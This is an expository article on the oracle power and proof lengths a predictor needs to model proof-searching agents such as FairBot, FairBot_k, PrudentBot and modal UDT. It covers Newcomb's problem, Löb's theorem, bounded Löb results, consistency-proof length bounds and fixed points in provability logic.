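# How much oracle power a predictor needs to model a proof-searching agent

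## Agents that act on proofs, and the predictors that try to model them

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory in which an agent makes a choice that a predictor has already foreseen. Robert Nozick presented it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who first formulated it. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes. The predictor, often named Omega, put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box beforehand if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty otherwise.

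Most of the literature is about what the agent ought to do. A smaller literature is about what Omega must be able to compute, or assume as axioms, to predict the agent correctly. This question is imprecise when the agent is a person. It belongs to computability theory when the agent is a program, and also to logic when the agent chooses by searching for proofs. A proof-searching agent is a program or formula whose action depends on whether certain sentences have proofs, and those sentences are often about the agent's own action. To predict such an agent, Omega has to reason about an agent that may be reasoning about Omega.

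In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev and Nesov (2011) wrote Newcomb's problem as a short program U, which represents the universe and calls the agent's program A. A returns 1 to take one box and 2 to take both.

- Box 1 holds 1,000.
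- Box 2 holds 1,000,000 if A() = 1, and 0 if not.
- U returns the contents of box 2 if A() = 1, and the contents of both boxes if not.

Omega is the call to A in the second line. It predicts the agent by running it, so it needs exactly as much computing power as the agent. Both calls to A return the same value, so the agent can leave with $1,000,000 or $1,000, but never $0 or $1,001,000. The problem is harder when Omega has less power than the agent, or a different kind of power.

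### What Peano Arithmetic can prove about its own proofs

A search for proofs needs a fixed set of axioms, usually Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. PA consists of a few axioms for successor, addition and multiplication, plus the induction scheme. By induction, if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. A fixed coding turns formulas, programs and proofs into numbers, so sentences of arithmetic can express facts about them.

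We write PA ⊢ φ when φ has a proof in PA, and □φ for the arithmetical sentence expressing that some number p codes such a proof. PA ⊢ φ is a claim about PA made from outside it, while □φ is itself a sentence of arithmetic, which PA may or may not be able to prove.

PA is sound if everything it proves is true of the whole numbers. It is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, written ⊥. Consistency is weaker than soundness, and the sentence ¬□⊥ expresses it. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves that PA is sound. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, then it does not prove ¬□⊥.

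Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, generalises this. If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ. The sentence □φ → φ looks harmless, since it only expresses that a proof of φ would be right about φ. Yet PA can prove it only for those φ that PA already proves. The derivation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out, uses three facts about □:

- if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ;
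- PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ);
- PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

It also uses the diagonal lemma, the standard tool for self-reference. For any property that arithmetic can express, the lemma supplies a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. Assume PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Then:

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ with PA ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. By the first two facts, PA ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
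3. The third fact gives PA ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ, so PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
4. With the assumption, PA ⊢ □ψ → φ.
5. Step 4 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1, so PA ⊢ ψ. Hence PA ⊢ □ψ, and by step 4, PA ⊢ φ.

Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥, because ¬□⊥ is the same sentence as □⊥ → ⊥. It matters a great deal for predictors because it implies that a consistent PA never proves that an unlimited search through PA's proofs will fail to find a proof of φ, even when the failure is obvious from outside PA. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, and this fact is itself provable in PA: PA ⊢ □⊥ → □φ for every φ. So if PA proved ¬□φ for any φ, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

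The natural repair is to add the missing axiom, that PA is consistent, which gives PA+1. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. Equivalently, PA+n is PA plus the single axiom ¬□…□⊥ with n boxes. Each system can prove that certain proof searches fail, which the systems before it cannot prove.

### Two agents

FairBot comes from work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) let the players read each other's source code. Their agents are formulas of arithmetic with one free variable. Agent X cooperates (C) with agent Y if substituting Y's code number for the variable in X gives a true sentence, and defects (D) if it gives a false one. Such an agent has a definite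 action even when a program searching for proofs would run forever.

FairBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:

FB(X) = C ↔ □[X(FB) = C].

If PA is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, since it cooperates only when its opponent does. Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look self-consistent, and if each player simulated the other to find out, the simulations would never end. Let P be the sentence that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and Q the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. By the definition of FairBot, PA ⊢ □P → Q and PA ⊢ □Q → P. A proof of P ∧ Q would yield proofs of both P and Q, so PA ⊢ □(P ∧ Q) → (P ∧ Q). By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P ∧ Q.

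The argument also applies when the two programs are not identical. Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, as do some FairBots that search different formal systems. FairBots reach mutual cooperation rather than mutual defection because each cooperates on finding a proof that the other will cooperate. By the same theorem, two agents built to defect on finding a proof of the other's defection, and to cooperate otherwise, would both defect.

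Against DefectBot, which always defects, FairBot shows the weakness of PA described above. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Hence PA ⊢ [FB(DB) = C] ↔ □⊥. Anyone who trusts PA can see that FairBot defects, and PA+1 proves it, but PA does not.

The second agent is the payoff-searching agent, usually called modal UDT. It knows the source code of its universe U and of itself, and has a list of possible payoffs and a list of possible actions. Starting from the best payoff u and working down, it takes each action a in turn and looks for a PA proof of

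A() = a → U() = u.

It performs the first action for which it finds such a proof. If every search fails, it performs a default action.

Suppose PA is sound and the search stops at payoff u with action a. The agent then does a, and because the implication it proved is true, it receives u. This result determines the agent's choice in Slepnev and Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem. The search cannot stop at $1,001,000, because the universe never pays that sum. It cannot stop at $1,000,000 with two-boxing, because two-boxing pays $1,000. The code of U is enough to prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so the search finds a proof and the agent takes one box.

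It matters that the payoff-searching agent tries the highest payoff first. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that doesn't search in this order. It chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and receives whichever it takes. It looks for proofs of sentences of the form "taking the 5 yields x, and taking the 10 yields y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because an implication with a false antecedent is true. So PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P, so the agent takes the $5. (The agent's search has a time limit, and the result holds when the limit is long enough.) The payoff-searching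 agent starts at $10, easily proves from the code that it can get that payoff, and takes the $10. In a universe where no proof connects any action to the best payoff, though, it settles for the highest payoff it can prove.

### Ranking questions by the oracle they need

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks sentences of arithmetic by their unbounded quantifiers, the phrases "some number" and "all numbers" with no limit on how large the number can be. In its lowest levels, shown below, R stands for any condition that a program can check for given numbers.

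| Class | Form | Example | What settles every such sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | for some x, R(x) | This program halts | Halting oracle (0′) |
| Π1 | for all x, R(x) | This program never halts | Halting oracle (0′) |
| Σ2 | for some x, for all y, R(x, y) | This program halts on only finitely many inputs | Second-level oracle (0″) |
| Π2 | for all x, for some y, R(x, y) | This program halts on every input | Second-level oracle (0″) |

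An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for correct answers to every question of a fixed type. The halting oracle determines whether any given ordinary program halts, which no ordinary program can do in general. The second-level oracle does the same for programs that can consult a halting oracle. Under Emil Post's theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* states for all levels, each further alternation between "some" and "all" in a statement requires an oracle one level higher.

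"PA proves φ" is a Σ1 sentence, however many quantifiers φ contains. It means that some number codes a proof of φ, and checking whether a given number does so is mechanical. A program that goes through all the proofs in order and stops when it reaches one of φ halts exactly when φ has a proof, so a single question to the halting oracle determines whether PA proves φ. FairBot's cooperation is therefore a Σ1 fact and its defection a Π1 fact. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, since the number in question exists and PA can verify it, but it doesn't prove some true Π1 sentences, including the one that states its own consistency.

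### An agent that does the opposite of the prediction

Some agents are constructed so that a given predictor is wrong about them. Let Omega be any procedure that takes an agent's source code and always answers 1 or 2. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own source code, so we can write an agent that runs Omega on its own code and does the opposite of what Omega predicts. Omega always answers, so the agent always acts, doing 2 if Omega answers 1 and 1 if Omega answers 2.

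The argument assumes that the agent can run Omega. If Omega consults a halting oracle, the contrary agent needs a halting oracle too. A halting oracle is enough to predict every ordinary program, including those that never reach a decision, so no ordinary program can be contrary to such an Omega. If the agents have the same oracle, one of them can again be contrary to Omega, unless Omega has a second-level oracle. So no predictor that always gives a definite answer is right about every agent able to consult it. A predictor can be right about agents that cannot consult it, or it can sometimes give no answer. Reflective oracles instead avoid the problem by answering some questions at random.

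Slepnev and Nesov use the contrary step to prevent spurious proofs. Their agent is like the payoff-searching agent but first applies a rule they call playing chicken with the universe: if the formal system S proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes it at once. Any such proof would therefore have a false conclusion. If S is sound, it never rules out any of the agent's actions, and spurious proofs like the one that led to the $5 bill cannot arise. This also means that a predictor that relies on proofs in S cannot predict what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, S cannot prove that the agent will one-box, because that would rule out two-boxing and trigger the rule. The agent does one-box, and any system that proves S sound can prove this.

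### Running, asking and proving

FairBot's game against DefectBot shows that "predicting an agent" might mean three different things. One is to run the agent as a program. A predictor that runs FairBot waits forever, because FairBot keeps searching for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and never finds one. The predictor never learns that the search is hopeless. Running an agent works only if the agent finishes and isn't itself waiting for the predictor.

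A predictor with a halting oracle learns that the agent's proof search never halts and announces that the agent will defect. The oracle's answer is always correct, but it is only a yes or no, without a proof that anyone else could check.

A predictor can also look for a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. It finds none in PA, but it finds one in PA+1, which gives it a reason for its prediction that other agents can verify or anticipate. The predictor must then rely on the axioms, which can be false even if they are consistent. For example, by Gödel's second theorem, PA together with the false axiom □⊥ is consistent if PA is. That system proves that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so a predictor that trusted it would be wrong.

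### When a prediction needs an oracle at all

Predicting the choice of one agent in one fixed universe requires no oracle power. The choice is 1 or 2, so either "print 1" or "print 2" is a correct predictor, even if nobody knows which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns of a similar confusion over the word "undecidable", which can mean that one system neither proves nor refutes a particular sentence, or that no method answers every question in an infinite class. Only the second meaning concerns computing power.

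Omega again needs a certain amount of power when it has to predict a class of agents, because a single procedure must then take any agent in the class, together with its universe, and return the right action. The contrary agent and the hierarchy of oracles are both relevant to this version of the question, and the answer depends on which agents are in the class.

The other way to make the question substantial is to require that a specified formal system prove the predictor correct. "Print D" correctly predicts FairBot against DefectBot. PA+1 proves this and PA does not, so meeting the requirement depends on the system's axioms rather than the predictor's computing power.

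In Newcomb's problem, the agent's payoff depends on whether the predictor is provably correct, because the agent acts on what it can prove about the predictor. Suppose "print 1" replaces the Omega that runs the agent. The opaque box is now always full, so the payoff-searching agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and takes both. The prediction is wrong, although it was right about the same agent when Omega ran it. If the program is "print 2" instead, the opaque box is always empty, the best payoff the agent can prove is $1,000, and it again takes both boxes. This Omega has no computing power, yet its prediction is correct. The agent still gets only $1,000, compared with $1,000,000 from the Omega that runs it, because nothing in the code connects the content of the box to what the agent does.

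## Predicting an agent whose proof search has a length limit

A predictor that runs FairBot may wait forever, but limiting the length of proofs prevents this. An agent that considers only proofs of at most N symbols has finitely many strings to check, so it always halts, and a predictor without an oracle can run it to see what it does. This holds even when two such agents search for proofs about each other, since each only checks proofs and never runs the other.

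The list is very long, though. Suppose the formal system has an alphabet of 50 symbols and N is 100. There are about 50^100, or 10^170, strings of at most 100 symbols. A computer that checked 10^18 strings a second would need about 10^152 seconds, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Each extra symbol multiplies the work by about 50, so N = 200 gives about 10^340 strings. Even 200 symbols is a tight limit, since one line of a formal proof can be longer than that.

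If the agent tries short strings first and stops at the first proof it finds, the search time depends on the length of the shortest proof. If the list contains no proof, the agent has to check every string on it.

### Faster ways to search

In *The Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlák (1998) treats it as a basic requirement of any proof system that a program can check a proof in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the proof's length. Searching for a proof of limited length is therefore a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. In *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, Buss (1995) showed that it is NP-complete, or as hard as anything in NP, to decide whether a sentence of first-order logic, the logic underlying PA and ZFC, has a proof of at most k symbols.

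Lance Fortnow points out in his blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that if P = NP, a program could find reasonably short formal proofs efficiently. Whether P = NP is still open. The best proven lower bound on the time an ordinary deterministic machine needs to decide k-symbol provability is roughly k steps, while exhaustive search takes roughly 50^k. Gödel claimed this lower bound in a letter to John von Neumann, and Buss proved it.

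In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT (deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be true) takes at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some constant c > 0. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), this implies that if a program can check a solution in T steps, searching for one takes at most 2^O(T(log log T)³/√(log T)) steps, compared with the obvious bound of 2^O(T). The new bound is still far from polynomial, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new 3-SAT algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

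### The diagonal argument with a time limit

A predictor with a very large step limit is still wrong about some agents whose limit is slightly larger. Let Omega be a predictor that answers within T steps, whatever agent it receives. The contrary agent, which does the opposite of what Omega predicts, needs at most T steps to run Omega and a fixed number of steps, c, for everything else. Omega is therefore wrong about an agent with a limit of T + c steps.

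Giving Omega more time doesn't help for long, because a new contrary agent can contain the new Omega. But if every agent in a class halts within a known limit, a predictor with a sufficiently larger budget can be right about all of them by running them. This resembles the hierarchy of oracles, with running time in place of oracle levels. (Reflective oracles with limited resources avoid the contrary agent by randomising, as the unlimited ones do.)

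Playing chicken with the universe has a similar effect on a predictor that accepts only PA proofs of at most N symbols. Suppose the agent searches all of these proofs, takes action 2 if one of them proves that it takes action 1, and takes action 1 otherwise. If PA is sound, there is no such proof, and the agent takes action 1. PA can prove that the agent takes action 1, because the search is finite and PA can verify every step, but every such proof is longer than N symbols.

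These arguments produce specific agents that defeat a particular predictor, but they don't imply that every agent with a large budget is hard to predict. For some agents, a predictor can use a short proof to work out the result of an astronomically long search.

### FairBot with a length limit

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a version of FairBot that a computer could run in principle. This version, FairBot_k, cooperates with an opponent if there is a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Like FairBot, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects, provided the proof system is sound.

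FairBot_k is easy to predict against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. CooperateBot's code yields a very short proof that it cooperates, so FairBot_k cooperates if k is large enough to allow that proof and defects otherwise.

FairBot_k against itself is more difficult to predict. The two copies cooperate for all sufficiently large k, even though each needs a proof that the other will cooperate and neither is instructed to go first. It seems that both searches should reach the limit and fail, even if k is 10^100. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, all of them either expected mutual defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

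The argument from Löb's theorem that works for the original FairBot doesn't carry over directly, because it takes no account of the length of proofs. Critch's version does. Write □_n φ for the sentence saying that φ has a proof of at most n symbols in a system S. The conditions on S are that it

- can represent every computable function;
- can write a number k with about log k symbols, as binary notation does;
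- allows abbreviations inside proofs, so that a long expression needs writing out only once.

PA qualifies if we add binary numerals and abbreviations to it.

The theorem also depends on how long a proof S needs to show that a statement has a proof of a given length. Let E(n) be a length that always suffices for S to prove □_n φ when φ has a proof of n symbols. S must also prove the general statement □_n φ → □_E □_n φ, where □_E has the limit E(n). Critch estimates that E(n) need only be proportional to n in a practical proof system, because checking a proof mostly consists of comparing strings.

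The parametric bounded Löb theorem is about a formula p(k) with one free variable, and a computable length limit f(k). The limit has to grow fast enough to exceed, eventually, every fixed multiple of E(c log k), whatever the constant c. If E is proportional to n, this only means that f(k) must outgrow log k. Write □_f for the box with limit f(k). The theorem then states:

If S ⊢ for all k, □_f p(k) → p(k), then for some threshold K, S ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

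The proof follows the derivation of Löb's theorem but keeps track of lengths. It uses two further limits, g(k) and h(k), where g(k) outgrows log k, h(k) outgrows E(g(k)), and f(k) outgrows h(k).

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a formula ψ(k) with S ⊢ ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)).
2. Reasoning inside S, suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. By step 1, adding roughly log k symbols turns it into a proof of □_g ψ(k) → p(k).
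3. S can also verify the supposed proof of ψ(k). This gives a proof of □_g ψ(k) with at most h(k) symbols, once k is large.
4. Together, these give a proof of p(k) of length g(k) + h(k) plus a multiple of log k. For large k this is less than f(k), so S ⊢ □_g ψ(k) → □_f p(k).
5. With the assumption of the theorem, S ⊢ □_g ψ(k) → p(k). By step 1 this is equivalent to ψ(k), so a single proof of some fixed length establishes ψ(k) for all large k.
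6. To get a proof of ψ(k) for one particular k, S only has to put the numeral for k into the general result, which costs about log k symbols. That is below g(k) when k is large. S can prove this too, so it proves □_g ψ(k), and by step 5 it proves p(k).

The last step explains the threshold. For small k, the fixed proof in step 5 is itself too long for the limit g(k).

Let p(k) be the sentence that FairBot_k cooperates with itself. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, so S ⊢ □_k p(k) → p(k) for all k. This is the theorem's assumption with f(k) = k, which grows much faster than required if E is proportional to n. FairBot_k therefore cooperates with itself for every k above some K.

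A predictor can therefore establish the result of this search with a proof much shorter than the search. If the general proof that p(k) holds for all k > K takes M symbols, Critch estimates that the proof for a particular k takes about 2M + log k symbols, plus a constant. The binary numeral for 10^100 has 333 digits, so raising the limit k from 1,000,000 to 10^100 adds only a few hundred symbols to the proof. The same change raises the number of strings within the limit to about 50^(10^100).

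This short proof also reduces the computation FairBot_k needs. If FairBot_k tries shorter strings first, it finds a proof after checking a number of strings polynomial in k, since 50 raised to a multiple of log k is a power of k. But the constant factor depends exponentially on M and could be astronomical.

### What a predictor still has to know

The theorem guarantees a threshold K but doesn't give its size. A predictor that meets FairBot_k with k = 10,000 cannot tell from the theorem alone whether 10,000 is large enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem for mathematicians: if the hypothesis of Löb's theorem has a proof of k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of the conclusion need? Part of the work is to check that S can prove that f(k) outgrows the other lengths. This condition is easy to overlook, but the argument takes place inside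 S, so it isn't enough for the claim to be true. Levine suggests starting with a weak system and two specific agents, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

The prediction of mutual cooperation also applies to many pairs of agents that aren't copies of each other. Let G be an increasing function, let X be an opponent with code of length ℓ, and let L = k + G(ℓ). Critch calls an agent A_k G-fair if S proves, for every such opponent,

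□_L [X(A_k) = C] → A_k(X) = C.

In other words, a proof of the opponent's cooperation is enough to make A_k cooperate, and the agent allows longer proofs about opponents with longer code. Critch's theorem on these agents has three conditions:

- k outgrows every E(c log k);
- some function f(k) lies strictly between the two in growth;
- G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(2^ℓ).

Then any two G-fair agents A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both above some threshold. If E is proportional to n, we can take f(k) to be the square of log k, and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. The extra allowance G is needed because the two agents can have different limits. An agent's code must contain its own limit, so an opponent with a very high limit has longer code, which makes proofs about it longer.

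A predictor that has proved two agents G-fair, and knows that their limits are above the threshold, can predict mutual cooperation without simulating them or knowing anything else about their code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) presents a machine-checked version of this kind of reasoning, built in the proof assistant Lean 4. Its library includes FairBot_k under the name DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". According to Levine, the system also automatically writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs.

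A more general method would cover agents with several conditions, including conditions on how an opponent behaves towards others. Provability logic is such a method for unlimited proof searches. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked for a version of that logic that tracks the length of proof needed at each □. A program based on this version could take two agents and return the length limit each of their searches needs.

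### Predicting that a search will find nothing

In all these examples of cooperation, a proof exists and the predictor shows that the agent will find it. Predicting that an agent will search and find nothing is harder. FairBot and FairBot_k both defect against DefectBot, but PA can prove this only for FairBot_k, because there are only finitely many strings to rule out. The obvious proof checks them one by one, so it is at least as long as the search.

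A better proof would show in general terms that the search must fail. PA has a short proof that DefectBot defects. If it also had a proof of at most k symbols that DefectBot cooperates, combining the two would give a contradiction in slightly more than k symbols. So FairBot_k defects if PA has no proof of a contradiction that short. Conversely, if PA had a proof of a contradiction with somewhat fewer than k symbols, a few more steps would prove that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot_k would cooperate. Predicting the defection is therefore about as hard as proving Con(k), the statement that no PA proof of at most k symbols ends in a contradiction.

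Gödel's second theorem says that a consistent PA cannot prove Con(k) for all k at once. For each separate k it can, and Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák worked out how long the proofs have to be. The results in Pudlák's survey are:

- For some ε > 0, every proof of Con(n) in PA has more than n^ε symbols. This holds for any sufficiently strong system whose axioms are easy to recognise.
- PA has a proof of Con(n) whose length is polynomial in n. The same is true of ZF, the axioms of ZFC without the axiom of choice.

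The lower bound comes from a sentence that, like the contrary agent, refers to proofs about itself. Let δ(n) be the sentence "δ(n) has no proof of at most n symbols." If δ(n) had such a proof, PA could verify it and derive a contradiction in q(n) symbols total, where q is a polynomial. So PA can derive δ(n) from Con(q(n)) with only a power of log n additional symbols. But δ(n) has no proof of n symbols or fewer, so any proof of Con(q(n)) must have nearly n symbols. Because q is a polynomial, this gives the lower bound n^ε for proofs of Con(n).

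The proof of the upper bound uses definitions of truth. For each n, a formula of size polynomial in n defines truth for formulas whose logical depth is at most n, and a proof of n symbols contains no deeper formulas. PA proves that axioms up to this depth are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. It then proves, for sizes 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n, that every line in a proof of that size is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, none of these proofs ends in it. No single formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic, which is one way to see why PA cannot prove Con(n) for all n together by this method.

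So a predictor that works in PA has a proof of FairBot_k's defection whose length is polynomial in k, while the list of strings is exponential in k. This saving is very large, but smaller than when FairBot_k plays itself, where the proof grows only with log k. The general bounds, n^ε and an unspecified polynomial, are also far apart, though the bounds for certain systems are much closer. Pudlák gives an upper bound proportional to n for suitable systems with finitely many axioms, and a lower bound proportional to n/(log n)² for a calculus in which a proof can introduce a name for any object already proved to exist. Actual numbers are scarcer. In *Goedel's Second*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Friedman calls the state of "hard numbers" for systems close to mathematical practice "rather unclear".

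When the predicting agent has its own limit, it matters whether the length is slightly above or slightly below n. Duclaux and colleagues traced the games they could not settle to the question of whether S can prove, in at most k symbols, that a false sentence has no proof of at most k symbols. Pudlák's bounds leave this open, because the lower bounds are less than k and the upper bounds may be more. PrudentBot, an agent that Barasz and colleagues introduced, faces a related difficulty. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. When the opponent is FairBot_k, proving the second condition means proving that FairBot_k's search fails. In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell listed the existence of a PrudentBot with limited computing power as an open problem.

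### What a stronger system saves

A predictor can avoid most of this length by using stronger axioms. PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent, so a single proof in PA+1 shows that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot for every k. The proof for a particular k only has to substitute the numeral for k, so its length is proportional to log k, compared with at least a fixed power of k in PA. If k is 1,000,000, the numeral has 20 binary digits.

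Pudlák shows that PA has a proof, of length proportional to log n, that PA proves Con(n). The proof uses the fact that PA is either inconsistent, in which case it proves everything, or consistent, in which case it can prove Con(n) by checking all proofs of at most n symbols. A predictor that trusts PA can conclude from this short proof that Con(n) is true. By Löb's theorem, PA cannot in general infer φ from □φ, so it needs a much longer proof to establish Con(n) itself.

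Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1971 that adding to PA any axiom it doesn't already prove shortens the proofs of some PA theorems even more. For any computable function F, however fast it grows, some theorem of PA has a proof of some length n in the new system but no proof of F(n) symbols or fewer in PA. A predictor therefore cannot make up for a missing axiom by raising its length limit according to any computable rule. This matters when a length-limited ZFC search is matched against an unlimited PA search in Newcomb's problem.

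The agent might also have stronger axioms than the predictor. Suppose FairBot_k searches for proofs in PA+1 and the predictor has only PA. To prove that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, the predictor has to show that PA+1 has no proof of a contradiction within about k symbols. If PA+1 is consistent, the predictor can always do this by checking every string up to that length. Freund and Pakhomov (2017) report in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* that Pudlák conjectured that no polynomial-length proofs exist in such cases. They found that PA does have polynomial-length proofs when the agent's extra axiom is slow consistency, which is weaker than the full consistency of PA. If Pudlák's conjecture is right, a predictor with only PA needs proofs whose length grows faster than any polynomial in k to predict this defection, while a predictor with PA+2 needs only about log k symbols.

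## Predicting an unlimited proof search without an oracle

An ordinary program can work out both players' actions when FairBot, with no length limit on its proofs, meets another FairBot, PrudentBot, or any of a large class of similar agents. Predicting an unlimited proof search seems to require a halting oracle, but this program avoids the search by filling in a small table of truth values until the values stop changing.

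### Agents as formulas

The method depends on Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL. This is ordinary propositional logic with one extra symbol, □, read as "PA proves that". GL has no numbers or quantifiers. Its axioms and rules are the basic facts about □ used to derive Löb's theorem, plus Löb's theorem itself. If GL proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, so GL captures everything PA can prove about provability in general.

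Barasz and colleagues call X a modal agent if PA proves that X's action against any opponent Z is equivalent to a GL formula about what Z does. The formula may refer to Z's action against X and Z's actions against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. It must be fully modalised, meaning that every reference to an action is inside a box. An agent that refers to no simpler agents has rank 0, and any other agent has a higher rank than the agents it refers to.

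| Agent | Cooperates with Z exactly when | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot (CB) | ⊤ (always true) | 0 |
| DefectBot (DB) | ⊥ (always false) | 0 |
| FairBot (FB) | □[Z(FB) = C] | 0 |
| PrudentBot (PB) | □[Z(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [Z(DB) = D]) | 1 |

PrudentBot's second box means that PA+1 proves that Z defects against DefectBot, because PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies it.

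Many programs that consult a halting oracle also translate into such formulas. If a program uses the oracle only to check whether PA proves certain sentences, each query becomes a box, and the program's code determines which action follows each combination of answers. For example, a payoff-searching agent with m actions and n possible payoffs makes at most mn queries, so a formula with at most mn different boxes describes when it takes a given action. The universe also has a formula, in which references to the agent's action can appear outside the boxes, because the universe can run the agent, while the agent can only reason about the universe.

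Suppose a universe pays $10 if the agent presses a button and $5 if it doesn't. The agent presses the button exactly when PA proves that pressing it yields $10. Let a be the sentence "the agent presses the button" and u the sentence "the universe pays $10". PA can prove from the code that u ↔ a and that a ↔ □(a → u). Substituting a for u gives a ↔ □(a → a). PA proves a → a, so the agent presses the button. The same translation works for versions of Newcomb's problem in which Omega also searches for proofs.

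### Solving the circular definitions

Two agents that reason about each other have circular definitions. If P and Q again state that each of two FairBots cooperates with the other, then P ↔ □Q and Q ↔ □P, so P ↔ □□P, where P appears on both sides.

Some circular definitions have no solution, like P ↔ ¬P, and others have several, like P ↔ P. The fixed-point theorem of GL rules out both cases when every P on the right-hand side is inside a box. It gives a formula that satisfies the definition and does not contain P, called the fixed point. This solution is unique in the sense that if PA proves that two sentences both satisfy the definition, it also proves that they are equivalent. For P ↔ □□P the fixed point is ⊤, so the FairBots cooperate. For P ↔ ¬□P, which defines Gödel's sentence "this sentence has no proof", the fixed point is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent.

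Barasz and colleagues use the fixed-point theorem to show that each player's action in a match between two modal agents is equivalent to a closed formula of GL, which is a formula with no variables. Such a formula is a definite claim about PA, like □⊥ or ¬□□⊥. It depends only on the formulas that define the agents, so a predictor can ignore everything else in their code.

Definitions that look different can also describe the same agent. In a variant by James Payor, an agent cooperates if PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". If A means that the agent cooperates and B means that its opponent does, this condition is A ↔ □(□A → B). The post *Is there only one FairBot?* notes that this is equivalent to FairBot's condition, A ↔ □B.

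### Filling in the table

A closed formula is true or false at each world in a chain numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The symbols ∧, ¬ and → have their usual meaning within each world. The formula □φ holds at world n if φ holds at every lower world.

World 0 has no lower worlds, so every formula that starts with a box holds there, including □⊥. In that respect, world 0 is like a situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At world 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0, but □□⊥ is still true. In general, ⊥ preceded by n boxes, written □ⁿ⊥, is true at the worlds below n and false from world n onward.

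GL proves a closed formula exactly when the formula holds at every world in the chain. (Formulas with variables need branching arrangements of worlds.) The chain also removes the circularity, because whether a fully modalised formula holds at world n depends only on lower worlds. A program can therefore start at world 0 and work upward without first finding the fixed point.

When FairBot plays another FairBot, both boxes hold at world 0, so both agents cooperate there. At world 1, each agent's opponent cooperates at every lower world, so both cooperate again, and the same argument applies at every higher world.

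| FairBot against FairBot | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First FairBot | C | C | C |
| Second FairBot | C | C | C |

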